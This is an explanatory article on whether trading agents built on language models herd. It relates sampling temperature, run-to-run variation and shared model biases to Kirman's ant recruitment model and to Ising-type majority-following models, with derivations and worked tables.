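# Herding among LLM trading agents, and what Kirman and Ising models predict about it

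## What herding means for trading agents built on language models

Herding in financial markets is the tendency of investors to copy one another, so that many buy the same asset at once, or many sell it. Economists have studied it among human investors for decades, mainly because herding can push a price away from the asset's value and then reverse abruptly. Since about 2022, developers have also built trading programs on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and let the model choose the trades. Many of these programs might end up on the same side of the market because they react to one another, or because they run on the same model and so tend to give the same answer. Two older families of mathematical models are relevant to the first possibility: Alan Kirman's model of ants that recruit one another to a food source, and models of majority-following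 that descend from the Ising model of magnetism in physics.

### From prompt to order

An LLM trading agent is a program in which a large language model decides what to buy, sell or hold and can place the order. The term excludes models that only score headlines or forecast prices for a human trader. Xia, You and colleagues (2026) drew a similar distinction in their survey, *Agentic Trading*. Of the 185 studies they gathered, 80 tested systems that output tradable actions, using historical prices, a simulation or a live market. They describe such an agent as a loop that takes in prices, news and company filings, consults a memory of earlier experience, reasons to a decision and turns that decision into an order. In some systems, several models play different roles, such as analyst and risk manager. For the study of herding, such a team counts as one agent as long as it sends one order.

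A trading agent's decision can be very simple. In a test from *AlphaForgeBench* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2026), agents traded bitcoin once a day through 2025. Each day the program sent the model a prompt built from a fixed template, with the past 30 days of prices and volumes and some standard technical indicators, such as moving averages. The model had to answer BUY, HOLD or SELL. On BUY the program put all available capital into bitcoin, on SELL it sold the whole position, and on HOLD it did nothing.

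A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and a sampling step then draws one. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely token. If an option has probability p at temperature 1, its probability at temperature T is proportional to p^(1/T). If a model gives BUY 0.6 and SELL 0.4 at temperature 1, the chance of BUY rises to 0.69 at temperature 0.5 and approaches 1 as the temperature approaches 0. A hundred copies of this agent with the same prompt would split roughly 60 to 40 at temperature 1 and would all buy at temperature 0, even though no copy sees what the others do. Experimenters cannot always choose the temperature. *Machine Spirits* (2026), a study of LLM agents in simulated asset markets, used temperature 1 throughout because some GPT models accept no other value.

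In practice, a model can answer the same prompt differently even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering post from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this to the way servers group requests. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, can change the order of the additions. Two identical requests sent at different times can therefore produce slightly different probabilities, which is enough to change the answer when two options are nearly tied.

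Zhang and colleagues measured how much variation remains by running six models five times each on identical data and counting how often two runs of the same model chose the same action. Those models are now a generation or more old.

| Model | Matching decisions at temperature 0 | Matching decisions at temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88.2% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.3% | 81.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 83.9% | 67.9% |
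| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.0% | 70.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 75.7% | 73.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (range over pairs of runs) | 36–48% | 32–41% |

Five runs per model is a small sample, and the paper gives conflicting figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the higher temperature, 70.9% in one place and 79.0% in another. The high figures also need to be corrected for chance agreement. GPT-5.2 answered HOLD on more than 80% of days, and two unrelated agents that each held on 80% of days, bought on 10% and sold on 10% would match 66% of the time by chance. Grok 4.1 Fast held on only 55–60% of days, so its chance rate is nearer 44%. Both models' runs matched well above the chance rate, and since no run could see another, the excess must come from the same model reading the same data. Small differences between runs still affected returns, which ranged from roughly a 10% gain to a 30% loss across the five runs of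 Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Other differences between agents last longer than one draw. A developer can give each agent a different persona, such as a cautious pensioner or an aggressive day trader. Agents may hold different portfolios, and one with no cash left cannot buy even if its model chooses to. They may also have different memories; in *Machine Spirits*, each agent can see a set number of its own earlier answers. Finally, they may run on different models. Alpha Arena, a series of public contests run by the startup Nof1, had eight leading AI systems trade against each other, and ThinkAdvisor (2026) reported that systems in such contests made "wildly different decisions" from identical instructions. These lasting differences make decisions more varied across a population, but they do not make an individual agent change its mind. The theories of herding require such changes, which sampling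 produces.

### How far from even chance can go

The average position, m, is the number of buyers minus the number of sellers, divided by the total number of agents. It runs from −1 when everyone sells to +1 when everyone buys. A population is one-sided when m is far from zero. Physicists call this polarization, but in everyday use that word describes a population split into two camps, which has an average position near zero.

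Some imbalance between buyers and sellers arises by luck alone. If each agent flips a fair coin, and a buy counts as +1 and a sell as −1, each flip has mean 0 and variance 1. The average of N independent flips, m, has variance 1/N and standard deviation 1/√N, which is 0.1 for 100 agents and 0.01 for 10,000. A split of 60 buyers to 40 sellers gives m = 0.2, two standard deviations from zero, and an imbalance at least that large occurs in about one trial in eighteen. A split of 6,000 to 4,000 gives the same m but is twenty standard deviations from zero, too far to arise by luck.

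Two adjustments matter for LLM agents. The first is for agents that hold. They add nothing to the difference between buyers and sellers but still count in the total, so they reduce the chance variation in the average position. If 80 of 100 agents hold on a given day and the other 20 flip coins to decide whether to buy or sell, the standard deviation is about 0.045, compared with 0.1 when all 100 flip coins. The second is for a shared lean. If every agent independently buys with probability 0.6 and otherwise sells, the average position stays around 0.2 however many agents there are, because the lean does not average out. Errors that rise and fall together across agents do not average out either, so the average position of many similar agents can vary as much as that of a few independent ones.

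### Imitation and shared causes

Agents' choices can be more one-sided than chance would produce for two reasons. One is imitation, where an agent changes its choice because it saw what other agents chose. The other is a shared cause, which is anything that makes agents agree without imitation, such as a common model, prompt, data feed or news item. Herding, in the strict sense, is one-sidedness caused by imitation.

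*Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, a review by Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001) published by the International Monetary Fund, distinguishes true or "intentional" herding from "spurious" herding. An investor herds intentionally if she would have invested without knowing what others decided, but decides not to after learning that they stayed out, or the reverse. Herding is spurious when people who face similar problems with similar information reach similar decisions separately, as when investors everywhere sell shares because interest rates have jumped.

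In their example of the true kind, 20 of 100 investors think an emerging market is worth entering, 80 think it is not, and none knows the others' views. On the scale above, with entering as +1 and staying out as −1, their average private opinion is −0.6. If the first few to decide happen to be optimists, some of the pessimists may take those decisions as evidence and follow. Most of the 100 can then end up in a market they would have avoided if they had pooled their information.

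Trading records alone rarely separate the two explanations. Liberty Street Economics' *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (2015), a post from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, criticized empirical work for labelling clusters of similar trades as herding, although a common reaction to public announcements would produce the same clusters. LLM agents can make the explanations harder to separate, since copies of one model share far more than any two fund managers do. But with LLM agents, unlike human investors, an experimenter can test for imitation by putting the same question to the same model twice, once with other agents' choices in the prompt and once without.

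Bikhchandani and Sharma call spurious herding efficient because the investors they have in mind respond to real information. That judgement does not carry over easily to copies of a model, because the copies may share a mistake, in which case their agreement contains no information.

Bikhchandani and Sharma also point out that every purchase needs a seller, so a herd of buyers can never include the whole market. The herd has to be small enough for others to take the opposite side of its trades. If LLM agents have an average position of +1, then somebody else, perhaps a human investor or a market maker (a firm that stands ready to buy and sell), sold to all of them. This limit does not apply in experiments where agents only state a choice.

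Hansen and Lee (2025), in the Federal Reserve working paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, describe collusion as strategic, deliberate coordination and herding as uncoordinated imitation. "Deliberate" is too narrow for machines, which can learn to coordinate. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2023), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found that simulated traders driven by reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) kept their profits above the competitive level "without agreement, communication, or intent". Collusion differs from herding in that the joint behaviour is profitable for its members, whereas a herd can lose money for everyone in it.

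### How agents reach one another

For agents to imitate each other, one agent's choice must have some way to affect another's. The most direct way is for agents to write to each other, and an LLM can read a persuasive argument to buy as easily as it can read a price. Messages are hard to fit into a simple theory because they carry reasons as well as choices, so their effect depends on what they contain.

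A cleaner test is to give the agent a visible count. The experimenter tells the agent in the prompt that, say, 70 of 100 others have bought, and records how its answer changes with the number. This comes closest to what the mathematical models assume, but real markets seldom provide such a count. Bikhchandani and Sharma think investors are unlikely to see each other's holdings of a single stock soon enough to act on them, and expect herding more at the level of an industry or a country.

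Every trader sees the price. If many agents buy, the price tends to rise, and an agent that treats the rise as a reason to buy follows the others without knowing they exist. *Machine Spirits* has this structure. At each step, six agents each forecast the next price before the experiment computes the current one. A price rise can also work against a herd, because it makes the asset a worse bargain and some agents will sell. Hansen and Lee distinguish herding from momentum, their term for behaviour that responds only to past prices. But when the price rose only because other agents bought, an agent that buys in response is imitating them indirectly, and a theory of interacting agents has to include that.

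Payoffs can link agents even when they observe nothing. *Ex Machina*, a study of AI investors, models a mutual fund from which investors can withdraw, a setup related to the classic models of bank runs. In such models, withdrawals by some investors impose costs on those who stay, so an investor who expects others to leave has a reason to leave first. Bikhchandani and Sharma consider such direct payoff links central to bank runs but not an important cause of herding in ordinary asset markets.

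### No news and nothing to choose between

These distinctions allow a strict version of the question. Suppose N agents choose between two options of equal value, such as two assets with the same prospects, and no news arrives about either. Each agent, asked repeatedly on its own, picks each option about half the time. If the agents can't see each other's choices, their average position fluctuates around zero, within a few multiples of 1/√N. When each agent can see what the others choose, does the population stay near balance, or does it drift to one side and remain there?

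Each condition rules out a rival explanation. Without news, agents cannot agree by reacting to the same event. If the options have equal value, the majority has no better information to follow, and an option does not become more valuable because others have chosen it. Requiring agents to fluctuate evenly between the options rules out a built-in bias. LLMs break this condition most easily, since a model may be biased towards whichever option the prompt lists first. If the group still becomes one-sided, and the favoured option varies between repeats of the experiment, interaction is the only explanation left. Recruitment in Kirman's model and the majority force in Ising-type models can both produce this pattern, though under different conditions.

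## Kirman's ant model of recruitment

Alan Kirman based his model on a puzzle about ants. In the 1980s, entomologists led by J. M. Pasteels gave a colony two identical food sources. At any time, most of the ants fed at only one of them, and occasionally the majority switched to the other. Kononovicius and Gontis (2013) report in *Control of the socio-economic systems using herding interactions* that nothing outside the colony caused these switches. Carro, Toral and San Miguel (2013) report in *Signal amplification in an agent-based herding model* that a setup with one food source and two identical paths gave equivalent results.

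Ants that chose independently would have split almost evenly, but ants recruit one another by leading a nestmate to food or by chemical signals. Kirman (1993) argued in *Ants, Rationality, and Recruitment* that recruitment and occasional spontaneous changes of source are enough to explain both the lopsided feeding and the reversals. He proposed the same explanation for how people choose between restaurants and for herding in financial markets.

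### Recruitment, one agent at a time

Suppose that each of N agents is on side A or side B, say buying or selling, and that k of them are on side A. At each update one agent, picked at random, has a turn. It changes sides on its own with probability ε, the spontaneous switching rate. It may also meet one of the other N−1 agents at random. If that agent is on the other side, the first agent joins it with probability r, the recruitment probability. The number on side A therefore rises or falls by one with these probabilities:

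up: (1 − k/N) · (ε + r·k/(N−1))

down: (k/N) · (ε + r·(N−k)/(N−1))

In each line, the first factor is the chance that the updating agent belongs to the side that would lose a member. The fraction that r multiplies is the chance that this agent meets someone from the other side. N updates make one sweep, so each agent updates once per sweep on average.

Over a long run the population spends some fraction of its time, π(k), at each value of k. Because k changes by only one at a time, the population must step up from k to k+1 as often as it steps back down. Physicists call this condition detailed balance. Setting the two flows equal gives

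π(k+1)/π(k) = (N−k)(α+k) / [(k+1)(α+N−k−1)], where α = ε(N−1)/r.

The Kirman ratio, α, measures spontaneous switching relative to recruitment. Subtracting the denominator on the right from the numerator gives (α−1)(N−2k−1), whose sign shows how α shapes the distribution. When α = 1, the difference is zero for every k, so all splits from 0 to N are equally likely. When α is below 1, the difference is negative for every k below the midpoint, so splits become less likely as they get closer to even. The distribution is then U-shaped, with peaks at the two extremes. When α is above 1, the signs reverse and the distribution has a single hump in the middle. For large N, the share x = k/N follows a beta distribution, with density proportional to [x(1−x)]^(α−1).

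If r = 0.5 and ε = 0.001, each agent switches sides on its own about once in 1,000 turns, and switches in half of its meetings with an agent on the other side. The ratio reaches 1 at 501 agents, where N−1 = r/ε = 500.

| Agents | Kirman ratio α | Pairwise correlation | Standard deviation of average position | Same, if agents were independent | Time with at least 90% on one side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
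| 100 | 0.198 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 68% |
| 501 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.03 | 6% |
| 10,000 | 19.998 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 | almost none |

With 100 agents, the population is usually one-sided, and all 100 are on the same side about 39% of the time. With 1,000 agents, an even split is the most likely state, but the population is between 40–60 and 60–40 only about 30% of the time, while 1,000 fair coin flips would almost always fall in that range.

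The pairwise correlation in the table, between the sides any two agents take at the same moment, equals 1/(2α+1). It follows from the variance of the share x, which Alfarano and Milaković (2007), in *Should Network Structure Matter in Agent-Based Finance?*, give as 1/[4(2α+1)] for a large population. Because of this correlation, the average position of the 100 agents varies about as much as that of one or two independent agents, and the average position of the 1,000 about as much as that of five. The correlation falls smoothly as the population grows, so herding does not end suddenly at the critical size of 501, where only the shape of the distribution changes.

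### Noise without a pull

In Kirman's model, recruitment is as likely to shrink the majority as to enlarge it. The average change in k at one update is the upward probability minus the downward one. Both contain the same recruitment term, r·k(N−k)/[N(N−1)], which cancels and leaves ε(1−2k/N). This remaining term comes from spontaneous switching, which on average moves the population back towards an even split. To see why recruitment cancels, suppose 90 of 100 agents are on side A. Each agent on side B is nine times as likely to meet an opponent as each agent on side A, but side A has nine times as many agents, so the expected number of recruits is the same in both directions.

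Recruitment makes the split between the two sides drift at random, and it drifts much faster when the sides are nearly even than when almost everyone agrees. With 100 agents split evenly, about a quarter of updates move an agent to the other side. When all 100 agree, nobody can meet an opponent, so an agent can only switch spontaneously, which happens in one update in 1,000. The population therefore passes quickly through even splits and stays one-sided for longer. If spontaneous switching is frequent enough, it pulls the population away from the extremes before it can stay there long.

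Biancalani, Dyson and McKane (2013) call such states noise-induced in *Noise-Induced Bistable States and Their Mean Switching Time in Foraging Colonies*. Without randomness, their equations have a single resting point, at an even split. They simulated the model with r = 1 and ε = 0.001, which makes the critical colony size r/ε 1,000. The distribution was U-shaped with 500 ants, flat with 1,000 and hump-shaped with 1,500.

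This is why Kirman described herding as the equilibrium distribution of a random process and rejected the description of it as switching between several equilibria. In a model with two equilibria, the population would settle at one and stay there until a shock pushed it out. In Kirman's model, the population doesn't settle at any value of k. *Schrödinger's ants* (Moran, Fosset and colleagues, 2020) describes the colony as being only in "statistical equilibrium". It keeps revisiting every split, and only the fraction of time it spends at each becomes stable. A population that is 95% buyers today is therefore not evidence that buying is a stable outcome, and it can later move to selling without any news.

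The result depends on how agents respond to one another. A Kirman agent copies one individual, so its chance of recruitment rises in direct proportion to the share of agents on the other side. In Ising-type models, agents consult many others and follow the majority, which makes the response curve S-shaped. Unlike in Kirman's model, imitation then pulls the group toward the majority on average, and two separate equilibria can appear.

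### How long a herd lasts

The same cancellation lets us calculate how long a herd lasts. Because recruitment drops out of the average change, each update multiplies the expected average position by 1−2ε/N. After t sweeps, or Nt updates, the expected position is about e^(−2εt) times its starting value. It falls to 37% of that value after 1/(2ε) sweeps, which is 500 sweeps in the example, whether there are 100 agents or 1,000. That takes 500 days if each agent decides once a day, or a little over eight hours if each decides once a minute.

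Moran and colleagues reached this figure by rewriting the model as a version of the Schrödinger equation, which gave them the decay times of all the model's fluctuations, the longest being 1/(2ε). They call it surprising that the switching time does not depend on recruitment at all, since one might expect agents that imitate more readily to form longer-lasting herds.

A simple argument shows why the memory time does not depend on N or r. Suppose all N agents are on side A. Over one sweep, an average of Nε of them switch to B on their own. Recruitment treats both sides equally, so a lone dissenter has a 1/N chance of eventually converting everyone. Multiplying these gives an average of ε successful takeovers per sweep, whatever the values of N and r. Because takeovers occur at rate ε in each direction, the memory of the starting side fades at rate 2ε, which gives a memory time of 1/(2ε) sweeps.

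This decay time is shorter than the average wait for a complete reversal, from unanimity on one side to unanimity on the other. If takeovers were instantaneous, that wait would be 1/ε, or 1,000 sweeps, as argued above. Biancalani and colleagues' approximation for small populations adds 2N/r sweeps to account for the time takeovers take. For 100 agents, the total is about 1,400 sweeps.

Recruitment does affect how quickly a herd forms. For a population that starts evenly split, Moran and colleagues' formula gives a decay time of 1/(4ε+2r/N), about 71 sweeps for the 100 agents. An experiment that stops after a few dozen sweeps could therefore miss a herd that was still forming. A run of a few hundred sweeps might show the herd but no reversal, and the experimenter could mistake the herd for a permanent preference.

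Biancalani and colleagues also suggested using the reversals to test the theory on real ants, for which ε and r are hard to measure. Experimenters would measure the average time between reversals in colonies of different sizes. For small colonies, this time should increase linearly with colony size, and the line's height and slope would give both ε and the critical size. The original ant experiments established the pattern but not its cause. Other mechanisms could also produce it, and Biancalani and colleagues present noise-induced switching as a hypothesis.

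### Whether herding survives in large populations

The table above shows that herding fades as the population grows if r and ε stay fixed, which is awkward for anyone who wants to apply the model to a market. Economists have argued since the 2000s over whether this is a real prediction or a consequence of how Kirman wrote the recruitment rule.

In Kirman's version, each agent's chance of recruitment depends on the fraction of others on the opposite side, a rule the literature calls local contact. Alfarano, Lux and Wagner (2006), in *Time-variation of higher moments in a financial market with heterogeneous agents*, analysed it alongside global contact, in which the chance per unit of time depends on the number on the opposite side. Under global contact, if an agent switches spontaneously at rate a and each agent on the opposite side recruits it at rate b, the Kirman ratio is a/b for any population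 size.

This choice can be hard to see in the notation. Moran and colleagues write the ratio as ε/μ, with no N in it, because their μ stands for r/N. (*Schrödinger's ants* prints the recruitment probability as μ/N, which Moran, Fosset and colleagues (2021) corrected to μN in a footnote to *From Ants to Fishing Vessels*.) In the example, μ is 0.005 for 100 agents and 0.0005 for 1,000, so ε/μ is again 0.2 and 2. Holding μ fixed as N grows assumes that recruitment strengthens in proportion to the population, which is the point in dispute.

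Alfarano and Milaković traced the difference to who can influence whom. In their model, each agent has a set of neighbours, and every neighbour on the other side adds to its chance of switching. The Kirman ratio then depends on the average number of neighbours divided by N. They simulated four kinds of network with 50 to about 5,000 agents. In three of them, the average agent had 10 neighbours at every size, and herding faded as the network grew, even in the one that had a few hubs with very many links. Herding survived only in the fourth, a random network in which any two agents were linked with a fixed probability, because the number of neighbours in such a network grows with the population.

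Irle, Kauschke and colleagues (2010) proved the corresponding limits in *Switching Rates and the Asymptotic Behavior of Herding Models*, and found that the speed of contact matters as much as the network. Under global contact, the number of switches per unit of time grows with N². With 100 agents, global contact produces on the order of 10,000 switches in the time local contact produces 100. Assuming global contact therefore means assuming that an agent in a population ten times larger has ten times as many encounters between its spontaneous changes of mind.

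The evidence for that assumption is mostly price data. Irle and colleagues note that financial markets gained many participants after the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates collapsed in 1971, yet price changes did not settle into the mild, bell-shaped pattern expected if herding faded as markets grew. They add that communication became much faster over the same period. The price data show that something keeps large markets turbulent, but they are indirect evidence about how traders influence one another.

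An LLM trading agent's probability of switching at a given turn cannot exceed 1, so with a spontaneous switching probability of ε = 0.001, a population would stop being mostly one-sided at about 1,000 agents, even if they always joined anyone they met from the other side. Showing every agent the whole population does not change this. If an agent sees 70 of 100 others on the opposite side and joins them with probability 0.7r, where r is its probability of joining an agent it meets from that side, it behaves as it would after one random meeting. Global contact in the economists' sense requires imitation to become stronger, or spontaneous switching rarer, as the population grows.

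The condition on spontaneous switching is probably the harder one for LLM agents to meet. An agent that chooses between the two sides with equal probability at every turn changes sides half the time, so its ε is 0.5. Then r can be at most 0.5 and the Kirman ratio is at least N−1, so any population of more than two agents is usually balanced. Kirman's mechanism requires agents that mostly keep their side between turns. A trading agent that usually answers HOLD, and so keeps its position, is closer to this than one that must choose between buying and selling every turn.

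Alfarano and Milaković found that a few independent agents, which do not imitate others, greatly reduced the swings of this kind of herd when scattered through the network. In their approximation, each independent agent adds one half to the Kirman ratio of the rest, so two are enough to lift it above 1, however many imitators there are. The independent agents keep introducing dissenting opinions, which the others then copy.

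If the agents that never imitate all hold the same side, they shift the population toward that side. Kononovicius and Gontis added agents with a fixed choice to a population under global contact, with a Kirman ratio of 0.5. According to their formula, two of these agents raise the average share of the population on the agents' side from 50% to 83%, even if the population is infinitely large. With 20 fixed agents and a Kirman ratio of 2, so that the others switched spontaneously much more often, the share was 92%. A few trading programs with a built-in preference for buying could therefore produce a lasting majority that looks like spontaneous herding but always favours buying.

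### Market versions

To turn the model into a market, economists add a rule for the price. In the version by Alfarano, Lux and Wagner, which *Time is limited on the road to asymptopia* (2022) sets out, there are two groups of traders. Fundamentalists have a view of what the asset is worth, p*, and buy when the price p is below it. Their total demand is N_f·V_f·(p*−p), where N_f is their number and V_f their average trading volume. The second group, often called noise traders, buy when they are optimistic and sell when they are pessimistic. Their demand is N_c·V_c·x, where x is their average position. The market clears when the two demands add up to zero, so

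p = p* + (N_c·V_c / N_f·V_f)·x.

The noise traders switch between optimism and pessimism the way Kirman's ants switch between food sources. *Markets, herding and response to external information* (2015) uses the same construction and describes the resulting model as closed to external information. If p* stays constant, the price moves only because traders recruit one another or change their minds independently, and it can stay far from p* for as long as the herd lasts.

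Carro and colleagues list several regularities of real prices that models of this type reproduce. One is fat tails, where very large price changes are much more common than a bell curve would allow. Another is volatility clustering, where large changes, up or down, tend to follow other large changes. Both follow from the way the noise varies. Opinion shifts fastest when the traders are evenly divided and slowest when they agree, so the price moves in bursts while a herd is breaking up and barely moves once a new one has formed. Quiet periods therefore last, and their mixture with turbulent periods produces the fat tails. A calm market in this model may also be badly mispriced.

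In other versions, such as the one in *Minimal Agent Based Model for Financial Markets I* (Alfi, Cristelli and colleagues, 2009), agents switch between trading styles. Fundamentalists push the price back towards a fixed value, and trend-followers push it further from its recent average. An agent's chance of changing style has a constant part and a part that grows with the share of agents already using the other style. Both parts are larger when prices make the other style look attractive, and a built-in asymmetry keeps fundamentalists in the majority most of the time. Bubbles and crashes appear when trend-followers take over. An LLM agent whose prompt leaves the strategy open could change style in the same way.

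Alfi and colleagues found that fat tails and volatility clustering appear only when the number of traders, N, is within a limited range, and they suggested that N might settle into this range on its own. Some traders leave when there are so many that the price hardly moves and they have little reason to trade, while the wide price swings in a market with few traders attract more. If Alfi and colleagues are right, a large market could stay turbulent without global contact, because the number of active traders would adjust.

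Economists have also fitted these models to data. Alfarano, Lux and Wagner (2005), in *Estimation of Agent-Based Models*, derived the fatness of the tails directly from the strength of herding and of spontaneous switching. Alfarano and Franke (2007) estimated a related model for a large set of Japanese stocks in *A Simple Asymmetric Herding Model to Distinguish Between Stock and Foreign Exchange Markets*. Noise traders dominated most of the stocks, while several major currency markets fell into a different class. *Volatility Cluster and Herding* concludes that herding alone can explain the behaviour of the German DAX share index. Its estimates unexpectedly imply that herding is about ten times stronger among fundamentalists than among noise traders. The paper suggests this is because a fund manager who goes against the majority and is wrong may lose her job.

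These fits are weaker evidence for recruitment than they may seem. Alfarano and Milaković describe two other families of models built to explain the same regularities, and in one of them agents interact only through the price. Neither prices nor trading records show who copied whom, and economists can seldom follow individual investors.

Moran and colleagues used satellite tracking to study 226 trawlers based in two Italian ports, Ancona and Pescara, from 2012 to 2016. The boats usually fished near home, but occasionally a sizeable fraction of a fleet moved to the other area together. Kirman's model predicts a beta distribution for the share of time spent in home waters, and an asymmetric version that allows for each fleet's preference for those waters fitted the data remarkably well. This supports the model but does not establish that the crews copied one another, because a randomly varying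 bias shared by all the boats, caused for instance by the movements of the fish, can produce the same distribution.

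## Ising-type models of majority-following

The Ising model started as a description of magnets. Ballesteros, Mena and colleagues (2025), in *Reconstruction of the Probability Measure and the Coupling Parameters*, trace it to Wilhelm Lenz and his student Ernst Ising in the early twentieth century. It treats a piece of iron as a grid of tiny magnets that point up or down. Each one tends to line up with its nearest neighbours, while heat flips it at random. At high temperatures the random flips overwhelm the alignment, and up and down roughly cancel. In a cold enough grid most of the magnets point the same way, even though nothing outside favours either direction. A two-dimensional grid can order like this above zero temperature but a single row cannot, so the outcome depends on which magnets are neighbours.

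The Curie-Weiss model drops the grid and lets every unit respond equally to the average of all of them. With agents in place of magnets, an agent whose turn has come picks option A with probability

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm)],

where m is the average position. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to +1 and almost equals its argument when the argument is small. The majority force, β, sets how steep the response curve is. At β = 0 the agent tosses a coin, and as β grows without limit it always joins the majority. If 60 of 100 agents are on side A, it picks A with probability 58% at β = 0.8, 65% at β = 1.5 and 77% at β = 3. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, found that this curve fits the answers of nine of the ten LLMs they tested.

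Physicists read β as the inverse of a temperature, which is separate from a language model's sampling temperature, though the two are linked in principle. Under the sampling rule given earlier, a model that follows the curve with β = 0.8 at sampling temperature 1 should follow it with β = 1.6 at sampling temperature 0.5. However, De Marzo and colleagues saw little change between sampling temperatures of 0.2 and 1.

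### Why the threshold is 1

Suppose all agents see the same average position m. Those who choose next pick A with probability P(m) and B otherwise, so their choices average tanh(βm). Over a sweep, the average position therefore moves at the rate tanh(βm) − m. It can rest only where the new choices reproduce the old average:

m = tanh(βm).

Plotting both sides against m shows the solutions. The left side is a diagonal line, and the right side is an S-shaped curve that passes through the origin with slope β. m rises where the curve lies above the diagonal and falls where it lies below. If β is less than 1, the curve starts flatter than the diagonal and stays below it for every positive m, so the lines cross only at zero and any imbalance shrinks. If β is greater than 1, the curve is above the diagonal for small positive m. It cannot exceed 1, so it must flatten and cross the diagonal again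 at some positive m\*, and by symmetry also at −m\*. The population moves away from zero towards one of these two points.

Linearising gives the same threshold, β = 1. For small m, tanh(βm) is close to βm, so m changes at a rate of about (β − 1)m. A small imbalance grows if β is above 1 and decays if β is below 1.

A lasting herd forms only if agents pick the majority option more often than its current share. If 55% of the others hold A, for example, agents must pick A more than 55% of the time. They pick it 57.4% of the time at β = 1.5 but only 54% at β = 0.8, where they still lean towards the majority, but too weakly to sustain a herd.

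### Above and below the threshold

At β = 1.5 the equation has solutions at m = ±0.86, which puts 93% of agents on one side. Starting from an even split, a chance imbalance of about 1/√N grows by roughly 65% per sweep, so a herd forms on a random side within about 5 sweeps for 100 agents and 10 sweeps for 10,000 agents. After that, a larger population is equally one-sided but fluctuates less. The average position varies around 0.86 with a standard deviation of 0.07 for 100 agents and 0.007 for 10,000.

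Unanimity requires a stronger majority force. When β is large, the share of agents who dissent at any moment is about e^(−2β), so the expected number of dissenters falls below one only when β exceeds ½ ln N, which is about 2.3 for 100 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. De Marzo and colleagues use this second threshold as the point above which groups reach full agreement quickly. Between β = 1 and this threshold, a group is lopsided but almost never unanimous.

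At β = 0.8 the population stays balanced, but its swings are larger than independent agents would produce. Over one sweep's worth of choices, independent agents remove all of an existing imbalance on average, while agents with β = 0.8 remove only a fifth of it because they partly reproduce what they see. The randomness in their choices is about the same, so the variance is 1/(1 − β) = 5 times as large and the standard deviation √5, or about 2.2, times as large. For 10,000 agents the standard deviation is 0.022 instead of 0.01, which is what 2,000 independent agents would show. (For 100 agents the standard deviation is nearer 2 times as large, since their larger swings reach the flatter part of the curve.) An observer who assumed independence could mistake these swings for lasting herding, but each one fades within about five sweeps.

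### Why reversals take so long

Above the threshold, a herd can still reverse by chance. Enough agents must happen to choose against the majority, despite the pull toward it, to bring the population to an even split, from which it can move to either side. Doubling the population doubles the number of agents who must do this, and because their probabilities multiply, the probability of a reversal is roughly squared.

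For β = 1.5, the average wait between reversals is roughly 20·e^(0.115N) sweeps. If each agent decided once a minute, a group of 50 would reverse about every five days, a group of 100 about every four years, and a group of 200 about every 400,000 years. If each agent decided once a day, these waits would be 1,440 times as long.

Bouchaud (2012), in *Crises and collective socio-economic phenomena*, considers this exponential growth the main lesson of the model, because it means a population can stay on the worse of two options. The better option wins eventually in principle, but in practice a large population will never reach it unaided. Holehouse and Pollitt (2021), in *Non-equilibrium time-dependent solution to discrete choice with social interactions*, worked out an example with 50 agents, a majority force of five times the threshold and one option slightly better than the other. Starting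 from an even split, the agents soon settled on one option, which was the better one only slightly more often than not. The odds of settling on each option were indistinguishable at time 10 and time 10 billion, although at the true equilibrium almost everyone is on the better option.

### A pull instead of noise

Recruitment in Kirman's model adds only noise, which shrinks relative to the population as N grows. But in the Curie-Weiss model, imitation pushes the average position away from zero once β exceeds 1, and this push doesn't depend on N.

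A Kirman agent behaves exactly like one that reconsiders with probability 2ε + r at each turn and then picks A with probability ½(1 + bm), where b = r/(2ε + r). This is an Ising-type rule with a straight-line response curve and b in place of β. Because ε is positive, b is always below the threshold of 1. With the values used earlier, r = 0.5 and ε = 0.001, b is 0.996, just below the threshold. In a large population, the same variance formula, 1/(1 − b), then gives swings about 16 times as large as those of independent agents.

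Mobilia and Redner, in *Majority versus minority dynamics*, built a model that connects majority-following with Kirman's recruitment mechanism. At each step three agents meet, and all three adopt the majority view among them with probability p or the minority view with probability 1 − p. In a group split two to one, majority rule converts one agent and minority rule converts two, so the average change is zero when p = 2/3. At that value the group behaves like Kirman's ants without spontaneous switching. Above it, the population quickly reaches consensus. Below it, the population tends towards an even split, and the time to consensus grows exponentially with the number of agents, N.

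The table compares Kirman's model with majority-following below and above the threshold. The first three rows give the standard deviation of the average position around zero.

| | Kirman, r = 0.5, ε = 0.001 | Majority force β = 0.8 | Majority force β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 agents | 0.85 | 0.2 | 0.86 |
| 1,000 agents | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.86 |
| 10,000 agents | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.86 |
| How long an imbalance lasts | About 500 sweeps at any size | About 5 sweeps at any size | About 2 million sweeps for 100 agents, and 100,000 times longer for each further 100 |

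The Kirman figure in the last row holds for every population size. Holehouse and Moran (2022) showed this in *Exact time-dependent dynamics of discrete binary choice models* by solving the Kirman model without assuming a large N.

With 100 agents, the first and last columns look almost the same in a short experiment. An experimenter can tell them apart by using more agents or waiting for reversals. A more direct test is to measure whether the slope of the response curve near m = 0 exceeds the threshold. At β = 1.5, an agent shown a 55–45 split picks the majority side 57.4% of the time, and distinguishing that from 55% by two standard errors takes about 1,600 answers. Showing the agent a 60–40 split reduces the number to about 440. If agents tend to keep the side they are on, the experimenter has to measure how often they leave each side and check whether more of them move towards the majority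 than away from it.

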